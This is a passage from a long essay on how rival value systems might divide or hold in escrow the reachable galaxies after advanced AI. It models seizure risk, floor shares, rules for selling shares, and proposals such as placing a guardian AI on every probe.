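Trade offers some protection. Forethought argues that if it costs little to improve the lives of digital minds, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. This works only if the minority has something to trade when the division takes place and knows which minds need help. Few people bargain on behalf of animals, which already exist, so beings that don't exist yet may also have few people to bargain for them.

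### Trading across time

Compensating people who discount the future is much easier, because patient people can give them what they want without giving up much. Suppose that a patient system and an impatient one each expect 20 galaxies' worth of resources in 1,000 years, and that the impatient one discounts at 1% a year. The patient system offers one galaxy's worth now in exchange for the other's entire later claim. The impatient system gets 1 galaxy's worth for a claim it values at 0.0009. The patient system repays the galaxy's worth out of the combined claim and ends up with 39 instead of 20. Both would gain from any payment between 0.0009 and 20 galaxies' worth, so they would mostly be bargaining over how to split a very large surplus.

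Nobody can hand over a galaxy's worth of resources today. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so its resources are effectively worthless to a system that discounts the future at 1% a year. Such an impatient system should want what is close. If probes travel at nearly the speed of light and stars are spread evenly, 99.7% of the value it sees in the stars lies within 1,000 light-years of Earth. That region contains something like 10 million stars, or one in every hundred trillion within reach. A patient system could give up its claim to all of them and lose very little.

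Gollier and Zeckhauser show why this kind of trade is efficient. In their model, a group has a new "cake" to share at every moment, and its members differ in patience. In an efficient division, the impatient members get a larger share of the early cakes and a shrinking share of the later ones. For example, suppose two systems each own half of a star's steady output forever, one discounting at 1% a year and the other at 0.1%. Suppose also that each doubling of a system's yearly share adds the same amount of value. If they trade freely at the start, they will divide the output like this:

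| Years from now | Impatient system's share | Patient system's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% |
| 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 256 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Both systems prefer this to an equal split every year. But the model assumes they can commit to the plan at the start. By year 500, the impatient system's new members would be living on a tenth of the output because of a bargain that mostly benefited their ancestors, and they might well want to break it.

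The incentives change when patient and impatient people want the same thing, such as more happy minds wherever they are. Trammell models two funders of a shared good. In the simplest case, the impatient one pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The impatient funder benefits from moving first, because it can spend heavily at the start and leave the later years to the other. When impatient people control most of the money for a cause, a rule that forces both to spend early is about as bad for an unusually patient funder as losing its entire budget. An early division could do similar damage to patient owners if it required them to use their galaxies or lose them, but they would be much better off if they could save.

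### Stratified Utopia

Groups with different values could make similar trades over location. Forethought imagines a future in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, which gives each side nearly everything it wants.

Nardo (2025), in *Stratified Utopia*, develops this idea in detail. Everyday values, such as raising children or having a good weekend, can be satisfied with limited resources and concern people and places nearby. More unusual values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can be satisfied further with more resources, wherever and whenever those are used. Earth and its surroundings therefore go to the everyday values, and distant galaxies and the far future go to the unusual ones. The result is a series of shells around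 Earth. The innermost is much like the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty, and those further out have longer lives, virtual worlds and non-human minds. The outermost might contain no conscious beings, only matter arranged in whatever way our idealised values turn out to favour.

Nardo supports the division with a small bargaining model. Let *x* be the fraction of near resources that goes to the unusual values and *y* the fraction of distant resources. Each side cares 100 times as much about its preferred kind:

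everyday values: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

unusual values: *x* + 100*y*

If the two sides split everything equally, each scores 50.5. If the everyday values get all the near resources and the unusual ones get all the distant resources, each scores 100. Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalises the parties' proportional gains, both select the second division. The benefit is this large because the assumed ratio is 100 to 1. With a ratio of 2 to 1, the scores would rise only from 1.5 to 2.

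The division could also work as a lease, with the everyday values getting everything for the first million years and the unusual values taking over afterwards. Nardo prefers permanent regions, because people can want their descendants and sacred places to survive indefinitely without wanting more galaxies. Under a lease, everyone on Earth would be turned into raw material for bliss when the million years ended. Trade across time has the same problem. A strict discounter would trade away the distant future for almost nothing, but many people who seem impatient might be horrified by what they had given up. A small region that they keep forever would suit them better.

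Nardo puts the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5%, the product of four rough estimates: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence, 45% that their holders still want different resources when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. The third condition could fail if people told AI systems to make them as rich as possible, since the systems might then compete for distant galaxies on behalf of people with no real use for them.

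One commenter complained that *Stratified Utopia* worked backwards from an attractive future to reasons for expecting it, and that it described the shells in detail but was vague about how anyone would get there. The commenter expected a war over the cosmos to end with one winner taking everything. Nardo accepted the point about working backwards, and explained that the essay began with the most desirable future and then assessed how likely it was. The commenter seems right about war. The essay assumes that each side would exhaust its strength defending what it cares about most, but a side with a decisive military lead would not have to choose what to defend.

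The same commenter raised the problem that each side may find the other's utopia actively bad. Someone who sees wild nature as a hell of suffering can't easily compromise with someone who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment is torture. Nardo replied that people who worry most about wild animal suffering usually care about its total amount, so the distant galaxies would matter far more to them than Earth. The scheme would fail with people who cared only about ending suffering on Earth, and Nardo had no good answer to that view but thought it was rare. Disputed holy places are a more common difficulty. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were torn down to make room for it. The commenter answered that the main question is how often values conflict like this, and that somebody loses badly in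 any future.

Another reader thought the essay's main distinction was misplaced. Someone might want a mechanical body and also care deeply about living near the historical Earth, while someone with ordinary human values might want vast numbers of happy, recognisable people in distant galaxies. On this view, people with many rival outlooks would compete for the outer shells. This is a serious objection, because trade by location does little for parties that all want as many galaxies as possible. It could settle Earth's future with little sacrifice but leave them in dispute over almost everything else.

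## When does a mixed scheme beat both extremes?

A mixed scheme, which divides part of the resources now and holds back the rest, can do worse than both full commitment and full deferral, even though each of those leaves some people badly off. How well it does depends mostly on how the risk of seizure changes as the parties withhold more. A small model makes this easier to see, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured anything like them.

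### A model of the deferred share

Suppose the parties put a share *s* of the resources in escrow and divide the other 1 − *s* now. Each galaxy gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of its best possible use. A galaxy divided now scores 0.5, because its owner uses it reasonably well but without the benefit of later reflection. A galaxy that stays in escrow until its proper release scores 0.9. If someone seizes the escrow first, they take everything in it, and each of those galaxies scores 0.2, since even a thief may do something worthwhile. With *h* as the probability of seizure, the average score is

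*V* = 0.5(1 − *s*) + *s*[0.9(1 − *h*) + 0.2*h*] = 0.5 + 0.4*s* − 0.7*hs*

The 0.4 is the gain on each galaxy from waiting successfully, and the 0.7 is the difference between a proper release and a seizure.

If *h* is fixed, the score changes in a straight line as *s* rises, so one of the two extremes is always best. The parties should defer everything if *h* is below 4/7, or about 57%, and divide everything now if *h* is higher. At a risk of 50%, full deferral scores 0.55, full commitment scores 0.50, and an even split scores 0.525, the average of the two.

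A bigger escrow is a more tempting prize, however, so the risk may grow with the amount withheld. Let *h* = *ks*, where *k* is the probability of seizure if the parties withhold everything. Then

*V* = 0.5 + 0.4*s* − 0.7*ks*²

The gain from waiting rises in proportion to the escrowed share *s*, but the expected loss rises in proportion to *s*², because a larger escrow is more likely to fail and more is lost if it does. The best share is 2/(7*k*), or everything if *k* is below 2/7.

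| Risk if everything is withheld (*k*) | Best share to withhold | Score at that share | Score for full deferral | Score for full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With *k* at 0.8, the parties do best by withholding about 36 of every 100 galaxies. With *k* at 0.3, they do best by withholding 95, but this beats full deferral by less than 0.001, which would hardly justify negotiating a mixed scheme. Mixing helps most in the middle of the table, where full deferral is risky but roughly as good as full commitment.

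Each galaxy added to the escrow raises the risk to all the others in it, so value systems that decide separately how much to deposit can deposit too much. Many small systems, each treating the risk as fixed, would keep adding galaxies until the risk reached 4/7. With *k* at 0.8, they would withhold 71% of the resources and score 0.50, losing everything they could have gained by waiting. Three systems of equal size would do better, because each would consider the risk its additions pose to the rest of its own deposit, but they would still withhold 54%, which is too much. An agreement may therefore need to limit how much goes into escrow, even if everyone who contributes is patient and well-meaning.

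The model assumes that a very small escrow is almost perfectly safe, which biases it towards mixing. If the risk of failure instead rises from 30% for a tiny escrow to 80% for one that holds everything, the best share to withhold falls from 36% to 27%, and the score falls from 0.57 to 0.53. If even a tiny escrow had more than a 57% chance of failing, the parties should withhold nothing.

### A comparison with taxes and expropriation

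Economists have studied a similar problem in governments that might seize private investments. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (Lukyanov and Ly, 2026) models a ruler who can break the tax rules after investors have committed their money. The ruler can seize part of what investors have left after tax, but not ordinary tax receipts, which go into a protected public account. Raising the tax on capital, while cutting the tax on labour to keep revenue the same, therefore leaves the ruler less to seize. Provided the labour tax isn't already too high, this makes an opportunistic ruler more likely to obey the rules. Investment can rise even though investors are entitled to a smaller share of the return.

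Floor shares could reduce temptation in the same way by moving galaxies out of reach. But Lukyanov and Ly point out that collecting taxes early would not give the same protection if the ruler could also take the receipts. They assume that a protected account exists and don't explain how it would arise or survive. The deferred-share model rests on a similar assumption, since it gives every galaxy divided now a safe score of 0.5. If the parties hand out titles to 64 galaxies that nobody can defend, a thief can still take all 100.

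Their model also limits how much investors can safely leave exposed. An opportunistic ruler is certain to comply only if the exposed amount is worth no more than the future benefits of being trusted. By analogy, a custodian who valued those benefits at nine galaxies could safely be entrusted with nine, or with 18 if half were physically out of the custodian's reach. But someone who has taken most of the reachable universe may never need anyone's trust again, so concern for reputation might protect a modest tranche but probably not most of the far future's resources.

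### Other reasons to mix

Mixing can also be best when the risk of seizure doesn't depend on the size of the escrow, for example because the parties have a few excellent uses for resources now and many mediocre ones. Suppose the score of a galaxy divided now falls steadily from 1 for the first to 0 for the last, so that the average is still 0.5. With a fixed 50% risk of seizure, a deferred galaxy scores 0.55. The parties should then divide 45% now and defer the rest, which scores 0.65 overall, compared with 0.5 for dividing everything now and 0.55 for deferring everything. This reason for mixing doesn't apply to the hedonists, whose returns don't diminish.

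Parties who dislike risk have a reason to mix even if all galaxies are alike. At the same 50% risk, a party that values an average score of *x* at √*x* prefers to withhold about 42%. The benefit is small. The party values that mixture the same as a guaranteed score of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for full commitment and 0.49 for full deferral.

The need for everyone's consent can rule out both extremes. Suppose there is a 20% risk of seizure, and one party is patient while another gets nothing from galaxies released late. If both must defer the same share *s* of their resources, the patient party scores 0.5 + 0.26*s* and the impatient one 0.5(1 − *s*). Without an agreement, the patient party expects 0.60 because it is ahead in the race, and the impatient party expects 0.25. The patient party will therefore sign only if *s* is at least 38%, and the impatient party only if *s* is at most 50%. Both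 could do better by dividing the resources first and letting each party decide when to use its own portion, which would give them scores of 0.76 and 0.50. But this postpones only the use of the resources, so it leaves nothing for a value system that appears later.

Learning by trying was earlier a reason to develop a tenth of a region first, and it can also make a mixed scheme better when seizure is possible. Suppose the risk is again fixed at 20%, and a properly released galaxy scores 0.7 if the parties have not yet used any resources but 0.9 if they have already used a tenth. Full deferral then scores 0.60, while using a tenth first scores 0.73. For all-or-nothing choices, Hanemann shows that the value of keeping an option open can't exceed the value of the information in the whole decision. A trial therefore helps only if its results could change plans for the remaining galaxies.

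The results also have to arrive in time. News takes years to reach us from the nearest stars and millions of years from other large galaxies, so early trials should take place nearby. But nearby resources are also the most useful to someone planning a seizure.

### Do secure shares make seizure less likely?

Supporters of floor shares may hope that they discourage people from seizing the escrow. Suppose three equal value systems put all 100 galaxies in escrow and each expects to receive a third. A hedonist who cares only about the average outcome would try to seize them if the chance of success were above 33%, assuming that failure meant getting nothing. If each system instead had a floor share of 10 galaxies, with the other 70 in escrow, a successful hedonist would finish with 80 and a failed one with nothing, so the chance of success would have to be above about 42%.

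This deterrent disappears if the hedonist keeps the floor share after a failed attempt, because the required chance falls back to 33%. The same happens if a successful hedonist can take the other two systems' floor shares. So an unconditional guarantee, which appeals to a tradition afraid of losing members, does nothing to deter a powerful group from gambling on a seizure. A better rule might protect a system's share against changes in opinion but take it away if the system attacks the escrow. However, rivals could then make false accusations to try to get the share.

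Fear of setting a precedent might also restrain a majority. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc, outgrow the other 49 and leave them economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might refuse to exclude anyone. Members of a majority might likewise leave the escrow alone, since a smaller majority could later turn on them. But Forethought finds some exceptions convincing. A shared ideology could hold the winners together, or they could all live under one government able to stop any group from breaking away. They might also use AI to make a binding promise not to split again.

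Early shares could also pay for an attack. To see what difference this makes, suppose the resources divided now are what make seizure possible, so that *h* = 0.8(1 − *s*). The score becomes

*V* = 0.5 − 0.16*s* + 0.56*s*²

In this version, withholding 14% scores about 0.49, slightly worse than full commitment and much worse than full deferral, which scores 0.90. No mixture beats full deferral. This version overstates the value of full deferral, because rivals would still have Earth's resources to fight with. But it reverses the earlier result without changing the value of any galaxy. The value of a mixed scheme therefore depends on how well the parties can stop early owners from using their shares to take the rest.

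### Competition inside the solar system

The Sun's energy and the planets and asteroids around it are the resources people could use soonest. They are a tiny fraction of what is within reach, yet whoever controls them might be able to take everything else. By the earlier estimate, launching 10 billion probes would take 14 seconds of the Sun's total output. A party with a thousandth of that output would need about four hours. A party limited to the sunlight that reaches Earth would need several centuries, although it could start with fewer probes and let them multiply. An escrow that held every other star could therefore fail if one party had enough of the Sun's energy to take them.

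Forethought considers how the country that leads in AI could outgrow the others without attacking them. Once machines can do nearly all work, a country can turn more output into more labour and so produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, don't trade, and follow Forethought's illustrative growth formula. The larger bloc has 86% of world output once it has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold. A country with less than half of world output would have a harder time, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

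Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. AI systems built in the United States might earn the most by directing workers and machines in countries such as Germany, which would put the new robots there too. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects far fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets and no human spy could join a company made up of AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest. This is a good argument about stolen secrets, but it is weaker for exports because rivals can take apart any chip or robot they buy. RAND, an American policy research organisation, notes that people on both sides often rely on competing intuitions and have no shared way to tell a temporary lead from a self-reinforcing one.

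A temporary lead could have permanent results if it came at the right moment. Forethought points out that a country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after other countries caught up technologically. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of those resources.

A head start in building solar collectors might allow that. If each party's collectors copy themselves and double in number every year, a party that starts four years early will have 16 times as many as its rival. If both keep building until the good orbits are full, the leader will hold 94% of them. With monthly doubling, a four-month lead would give the same share. The leader could also shade its rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, at least until heat became a problem. Nobody knows how fast such machines could multiply, and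 rivals might notice the construction and stop it.

Trapping everyone else on Earth looks harder. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) asks whether a first mover could do this by filling Earth's orbit with debris. It estimates that a launch beyond orbit now has only about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision, because the rocket passes through the dangerous region in minutes. In a pessimistic case with 500,000 times the present danger, 78% of launches would still succeed. Deliberate debris is more worrying, as Forethought estimates that around a million tons in the worst sizes and orbits could stop conventional launches unless shielding or avoidance improved. But putting thousands of tons into orbit quickly or secretly would be difficult, and the attacker would have to keep replacing debris that fell back to Earth.

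The parties to a mixed scheme therefore have good reason to control launches and large solar collectors before they release any resources, even nearby ones for ordinary use. Giving most of the solar system to people with everyday values, as *Stratified Utopia* suggests, might help a little, since those people are less interested in distant galaxies. But they could still sell their energy to someone who wants those galaxies badly.

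### Thinking while others compete

An escrow pauses competition for the resources in it. Pausing all competition would be much harder, because the parties would have to stop any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. People working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend, have instead discussed decoupling deliberation from competition. Each party would let its AI systems gather and protect resources while its people decided what they wanted. The people could take their time, then tell the systems how to use those resources.

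Without a common pool, there would be no single prize to seize. But by the time slow thinkers were ready to bargain, there might be a clear winner who didn't need a deal. The parties could guard against this by quickly agreeing at the start to divide the resources later, according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to before anyone knew who would win. The winner would then hold other people's resources until a release condition was met, which brings back the problem of escrow.

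Persuasion is harder to separate from deliberation, because people learn from those who disagree with them, but a rival can use the same conversations to manipulate them. If the parties think in isolation, they can't learn from one another, and may not know whom to trust when they meet again. Manipulation would also make waiting less valuable. In the model with *k* at 0.8, if manipulation reduced the score of a properly released galaxy from 0.9 to 0.6, the best share to withhold would fall from 36% to 16%, and the gain over full commitment would be less than 0.01.

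Protecting people from competition altogether also carries a risk. A community with a secure share could hold on to a false belief indefinitely, or never think seriously about what to do with its galaxies. Competition sometimes corrects such failures, though it also rewards beliefs that help people win, whether or not they are true. Communities might keep some of the useful pressure by competing to be good places to live, with no galaxies at stake.

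If the parties couldn't agree to delay settlement, they could send ships ahead and transmit instructions once they had finished deliberating. Each ship could require a secret code before it followed instructions. But rivals might be unable to check what a ship would do when it received a message, and anyone who stole the codes at home could take over the ships. Giving every party a trusted AI delegate on every ship would make secret orders harder to carry out. The delegates might also do much of the deliberating on the way, since they could think far faster than people and would have years to do it.

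## How would guaranteed minimum shares work, with the rest held in trust?

Guaranteed minimum shares let supporters of a value system agree to wait without staking everything on what later people decide. In the version introduced earlier, the hedonists, the religious tradition and the conservationists each receive 10 of 100 galaxies, and a custodian holds the other 70 in escrow. To set this up, the parties would list the claimants, fix the size of each minimum share, choose a unit for measuring shares, write a rule for the rest, and decide whether owners may sell.

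Nobody seems to have published a complete design of this kind. The closest works are the plan for sharing out galaxies at the end of *AI 2040* and a philosophy paper about how one uncertain donor should divide a gift.

### Who can claim a share

Columbus returned from his first voyage to the Americas in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future* treats their treaty as a warning about haste, since the negotiators had no maps and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. The treaty is also a warning about who draws up the list of claimants, since it exempted lands under a Christian monarch but gave no share to the people already living in the Americas.

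Floor shares could go to individual people, to organisations that represent a value system, or to states. Believers who leave a tradition would keep their personal shares but lose any share that trustees hold for the tradition, so the trustees could end up holding resources for a doctrine that fewer and fewer people want to support. The case for compensation rests on what living people give up by agreeing to wait, so it favours personal shares. Members of a tradition could still pool theirs, with a right to withdraw. Shares for states would be the easiest to negotiate, because governments would probably do the negotiating, but they would give whoever rules control of every citizen's share.

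With 10 billion reachable galaxies and 8 billion people, using a tenth of the resources for guaranteed minimum shares would give each person an eighth of a galaxy, or about 12 billion stars. That is far more than anyone with ordinary wants could use, but a hedonist who counts every happy mind equally would care only that it was a tenth of an equal share.

### How large a floor has to be

The guaranteed minimum must be high enough that parties who could insist on dividing everything now will agree to wait. For example, a party might get 20% in an immediate division, but expect an 80% chance of getting 5% after reflection and a 20% chance of getting 60%. It values a share *x* at √*x*.

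- Dividing now: √0.20 = 0.447
- Waiting without a floor: 0.8√0.05 + 0.2√0.60 = 0.334
- Waiting with a 10% floor: 0.8√0.10 + 0.2√0.60 = 0.408

The floor restores about two thirds of the loss. Restoring all of it would take a floor of about 13.3%. For the hedonists, whose returns don't diminish, a 10% floor is enough to bring their expected share back to 20%, from 16% without a floor.

The extra resources for a guaranteed minimum must come from other shares. Suppose five systems are in this position, and exactly one will be favoured after reflection. Without floors, the favoured system gets 60% and the other four get 5% each, which leaves 20% for outlooks that nobody holds yet. Raising those four to 10% each takes another 20%, which must come from either the favoured system's share or the share left for new outlooks.

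| Arrangement | Each loser | Winner | New outlooks | Value to each system beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide now | – | – | 0% | 0.447 |
| Wait, no floor | 5% | 60% | 20% | 0.334 |
| Wait, 10% floor, new outlooks pay | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0.408 |
| Wait, 10% floor, winner pays | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.380 |

Present claimants will prefer any reduction to come out of the new outlooks' share, since no one represents those outlooks in the negotiations. That would defeat one of the main purposes of waiting. A floor of 13.3% is impossible if the winner keeps 60%, because the shares would total 113%.

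These values leave out any improvement in how people use their resources. If the parties expect reflection to make a given share more valuable to them, waiting can be worthwhile even if the floor doesn't cover their whole loss. With no floor, the improvement would have to be at least 34% before these systems preferred waiting. With a 10% floor, the threshold falls to 10% if the floor comes out of new outlooks' shares, or 18% if it comes out of the winner's share.

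The floors in this example are top-ups, which the custodian gives only to a system that does badly. The three-system scheme instead hands over 10 galaxies at the start, on top of whatever the later decision awards. Top-ups tie up fewer resources, but they are only promises and fail if someone seizes the escrow, while owners might keep galaxies they already hold.

### Equal floors, floors by numbers and floors by credence

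The parties could make all floors equal, or size them by each view's number of adherents or by credence, meaning how likely each view is to be right. Suppose 40% of people are hedonists, 35% belong to the religious tradition and 25% are conservationists, while an uncertain outsider gives the three views credences of 50%, 10% and 40%. Thirty galaxies would then divide as follows.

| Rule | Hedonists | Religious tradition | Conservationists |
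|---|---|---|---|
| Equal floors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| By adherents | 12 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| By credence | 15 | 3 | 12 |

Equal minimum shares protect small groups but reward groups for splitting. If the tradition split into two churches, each of the four claimants would get 7.5 galaxies, giving the tradition 15 in total. Basing shares on the number of adherents removes that incentive but encourages groups to recruit or have more children.

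Setting floors by credence follows an idea that moral philosophers call Proportionality. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, define it as the view that someone with *x*% credence in a moral theory should use *x*% of their resources as that theory recommends. Their example is Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. Intuitively, she should split the money according to her credences. They note that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has spread money across "worldviews" in roughly this way, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supports the practice.

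Jane needs to consult only her own credences, but rival value systems have no shared credence, and the tradition would never accept an outsider's verdict that its faith is 10% likely to be true. Instead, each person could hold a share and divide it by their own credences. Someone who is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% in conservation would add 0.6 of a share to one side and 0.4 to the other. This would count adherents while allowing for mixed views, and nobody would have to judge how likely someone else's religion is to be true.

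Proportionality has problems even for a single donor, and two of them also apply to parties dividing galaxies. One is that it gives no advice when the options are indivisible, such as whether to push one man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. The parties would face a similar choice over a physics experiment that could destroy the universe. Either everyone may run it or no one may, so a view with 10% support can't be given a tenth of the experiment.

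Proportionality also doesn't account for how the separate shares combine. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. If neither is blocked, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If both are partly blocked, all the animals die. Under Proportionality, someone split equally between a view that counts all animals alike and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe would partly block both shafts, the option both views rank last.

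Galaxies are easier to divide than a rescue because what happens in one hardly affects the next, but people still care about what others do far away. Another of the paper's cases concerns a donor torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. If she splits her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. On both views, buying malaria nets would be better than achieving nothing. Hedonists and anti-natalists with neighbouring galaxies would be in a similar position. Each would see the other's share as wasted or harmful, and both might gain by spending part of their shares on something they all valued, such as relieving existing suffering.

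For this reason, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace simple splitting with bargaining between imagined representatives of each theory. Guaranteed minimum shares likewise work better as a starting point for bargaining than as the final division. If only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the available value, Forethought considers partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions.

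### Galaxies, energy or computation

Galaxies are easy to picture but a poor unit for a contract. Some are dwarfs with a few million stars and others are giants with trillions, and the far ones take billions of years to reach. The amount of energy a civilisation can obtain depends on its technology, such as whether it can exploit black holes. The amount of computation also depends on how efficient its machines are. A promise of a fixed number of joules or calculations could therefore turn out to be trivial or impossible to keep.

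Minimum shares are safer as percentages than as fixed numbers of galaxies. If each of the three systems is promised 10 galaxies and the probes travel at only 63% of the speed of light, about 25 galaxies would be within reach under Ord's cube rule, fewer than the 30 promised. Floors of 10% would shrink to 2.5 galaxies each, and the residual would shrink in the same proportion.

Identical percentages can be worth very different amounts to owners who disagree, as in *Stratified Utopia*, about whether near or distant resources matter more. An auction could address this by giving every claimant the same number of tokens to bid for particular regions. It would need to take place before rich people could buy tokens from poor people, or the results would mostly reflect wealth. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* leaves the question of which type of auction to use out of its main text for fear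 that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

### What becomes of the residual

The parties also need a default for the residual in case reflection never produces a decision. If the 70 galaxies would eventually be split equally among the three systems, each would get about 23. Supporters of any system who expected less than that from an honest decision would have a reason to stall, and they would still have their floor share while they waited. If the 70 would stay empty for good, the hedonists and the tradition's followers would be eager to agree, but the conservationists would be happy to wait forever.

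A lottery that gave all 70 galaxies to one system would weaken the incentive to stall for parties that dislike risk. If the tradition values a share *x* at √*x*, a one-in-three chance at 70 galaxies, on top of its 10, is worth about as much to it as 16 guaranteed galaxies. The lottery would not weaken the hedonists' incentive, because they value that chance at its full average of 23 galaxies.

None of these defaults leaves anything for outlooks that appear later. A fairer default would set aside part of the residual for them before dividing the remainder.

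### Whether owners may sell

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* the least bad plan it knows of. By one critic's account, its epilogue distributes claims to space resources broadly and lets people trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy up others' galaxies, so wealth from before AGI becomes permanent ownership of much of the universe. One variant sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. There is also a staged schedule for releasing resources. The epilogue guarantees a first allocation but not a minimum share, because people can sell all their galaxies.

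Ownership could concentrate quickly if people were free to sell their galaxies. As a rough calculation, if Ord's 20 billion galaxies were together worth as much as everything people now own, roughly $500 trillion, each would cost $25,000. An equal division would give everyone 2.5 galaxies, and someone with $1 billion to spend could buy 40,000. One reader of the scenario doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. But a shortage of money could also lower the price. If buyers had only $50 trillion and people offered half the galaxies for sale, each would cost $5,000, and $1 billion would buy 200,000.

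In *AI 2040*, few people would have to sell their shares to pay their bills. Astral Codex Ten describes a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. The likely sellers are people who don't care much about distant galaxies, and selling to someone who does is the kind of trade that makes *Stratified Utopia* attractive.

The critic replies that people would be selling years of life. Usable energy ultimately limits how long anyone can live or think, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The critic would therefore make shares inalienable, banning sales, long leases and the use of shares as security for loans. Many legal systems already forbid people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The ban would protect people from a mistake they could regret for billions of years, but it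 would also block the bargains between patient and impatient systems that benefit both.

The critic cites Russia's voucher privatisation as evidence, saying that ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and control passed to a few owners within a decade. The history only partly supports this. From October 1992, the government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they could exchange for shares, put into an investment fund or sell. Many sold theirs for a few dollars, when inflation had destroyed their savings and few people could tell what a share in a factory was worth. But workers and managers bought most of the shares in a typical company on special terms.

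The most notorious transfers came later, in 1995, when the government pledged some of its remaining stakes in oil and metals companies to banks as security for loans. It never repaid the loans, and the stakes were sold cheaply to buyers who were often connected to the banks. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this, because the government had never given those stakes to the public. In a floor-share scheme, they would have been part of the residual. The Russian case is therefore a reason to delay sales until people know what they own, but it is at least as strong a reason to worry about the custodian.

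The *AI 2040* supplement reportedly suggests a waiting period before people can sell, while conceding that this is somewhat paternalistic. In the United States, the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave Alaska Natives shares in new corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years. Before the 20 years were up, Congress extended each corporation's ban until its shareholders voted to lift it. That rule would suit the guaranteed minimum shares, since a community could allow sales once its members understood the stakes. Anything an owner later received from the trust could be tradable immediately.

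### Copying oneself to gain claims

If every mind counts as a claimant, anyone who can copy minds can create more claims. If 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 each made nine copies of themselves, they and their copies would hold 10,000 of the 19,000 claims, a majority. Ordinary reproduction could have the same effect more slowly.

The critic of the epilogue suggests counting all clones of a person as one claimant. That works for exact copies, but copies diverge as soon as they have different experiences, and a person could also design minds that share their values but are otherwise unlike them. The critic replies that forcing one's values on offspring would violate the offspring's rights, but it would be hard to distinguish forcing values on them from a strict upbringing.

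A simpler rule would split a claim whenever its holder splits, so ten copies would each get a tenth of a share. The parties could also close the list of claimants on a fixed date. The date should be in the past when they announce it, or groups will rush to increase their numbers before it arrives.

A closed list protects people now alive but disadvantages everyone who comes later. They would depend on gifts, inheritance and whatever part of the residual the parties had reserved for them. The custodian could not allocate that part per person either, because that would restore the incentive to make copies.

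### Guaranteed shares for autocrats and cruel value systems

One reader of *AI 2040* fears that a deal with China would let a dictator rule China's part of space forever. If states received shares in proportion to population, the Chinese government would control about 17% of the reachable galaxies, or 1.7 billion. Giving shares to individuals instead would help only if citizens could use their shares freely, so they would need a right to leave and take their shares along.

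Similar worries apply to religious fundamentalists. Defenders of the scenario reply that the alternative is an all-out contest to control what people believe, and that agreements to tolerate each other have worked better than religious wars. They also expect dogmatic settlers to change within a few centuries. One objector answers that believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their loyalty. The objection is stronger than the reply, because past dogmas softened among people who had no such tool. But it supports protecting the right to leave rather than refusing believers a share, which would give them a reason to fight.

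Cruelty is harder to tolerate. If a miserable galaxy is as bad as ten happy galaxies are good, a cruel system with one galaxy cancels the good in ten others. The usual answer is a short list of prohibitions that apply everywhere. *Carving up the future* suggests that people who disagree about almost everything might still agree to ban immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering.

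Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes applying such rules across space by putting a superintelligent AI system on every probe that leaves the solar system. The AI would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and would let no further probes leave without a copy of itself. It would stop people from taking others' resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise leave them alone. Crimes would have to be prevented locally because news of one in another galaxy would arrive far too late for anyone to stop it. Small risks would also add up across many settlements. If each of 10 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about 10,000 of them would.

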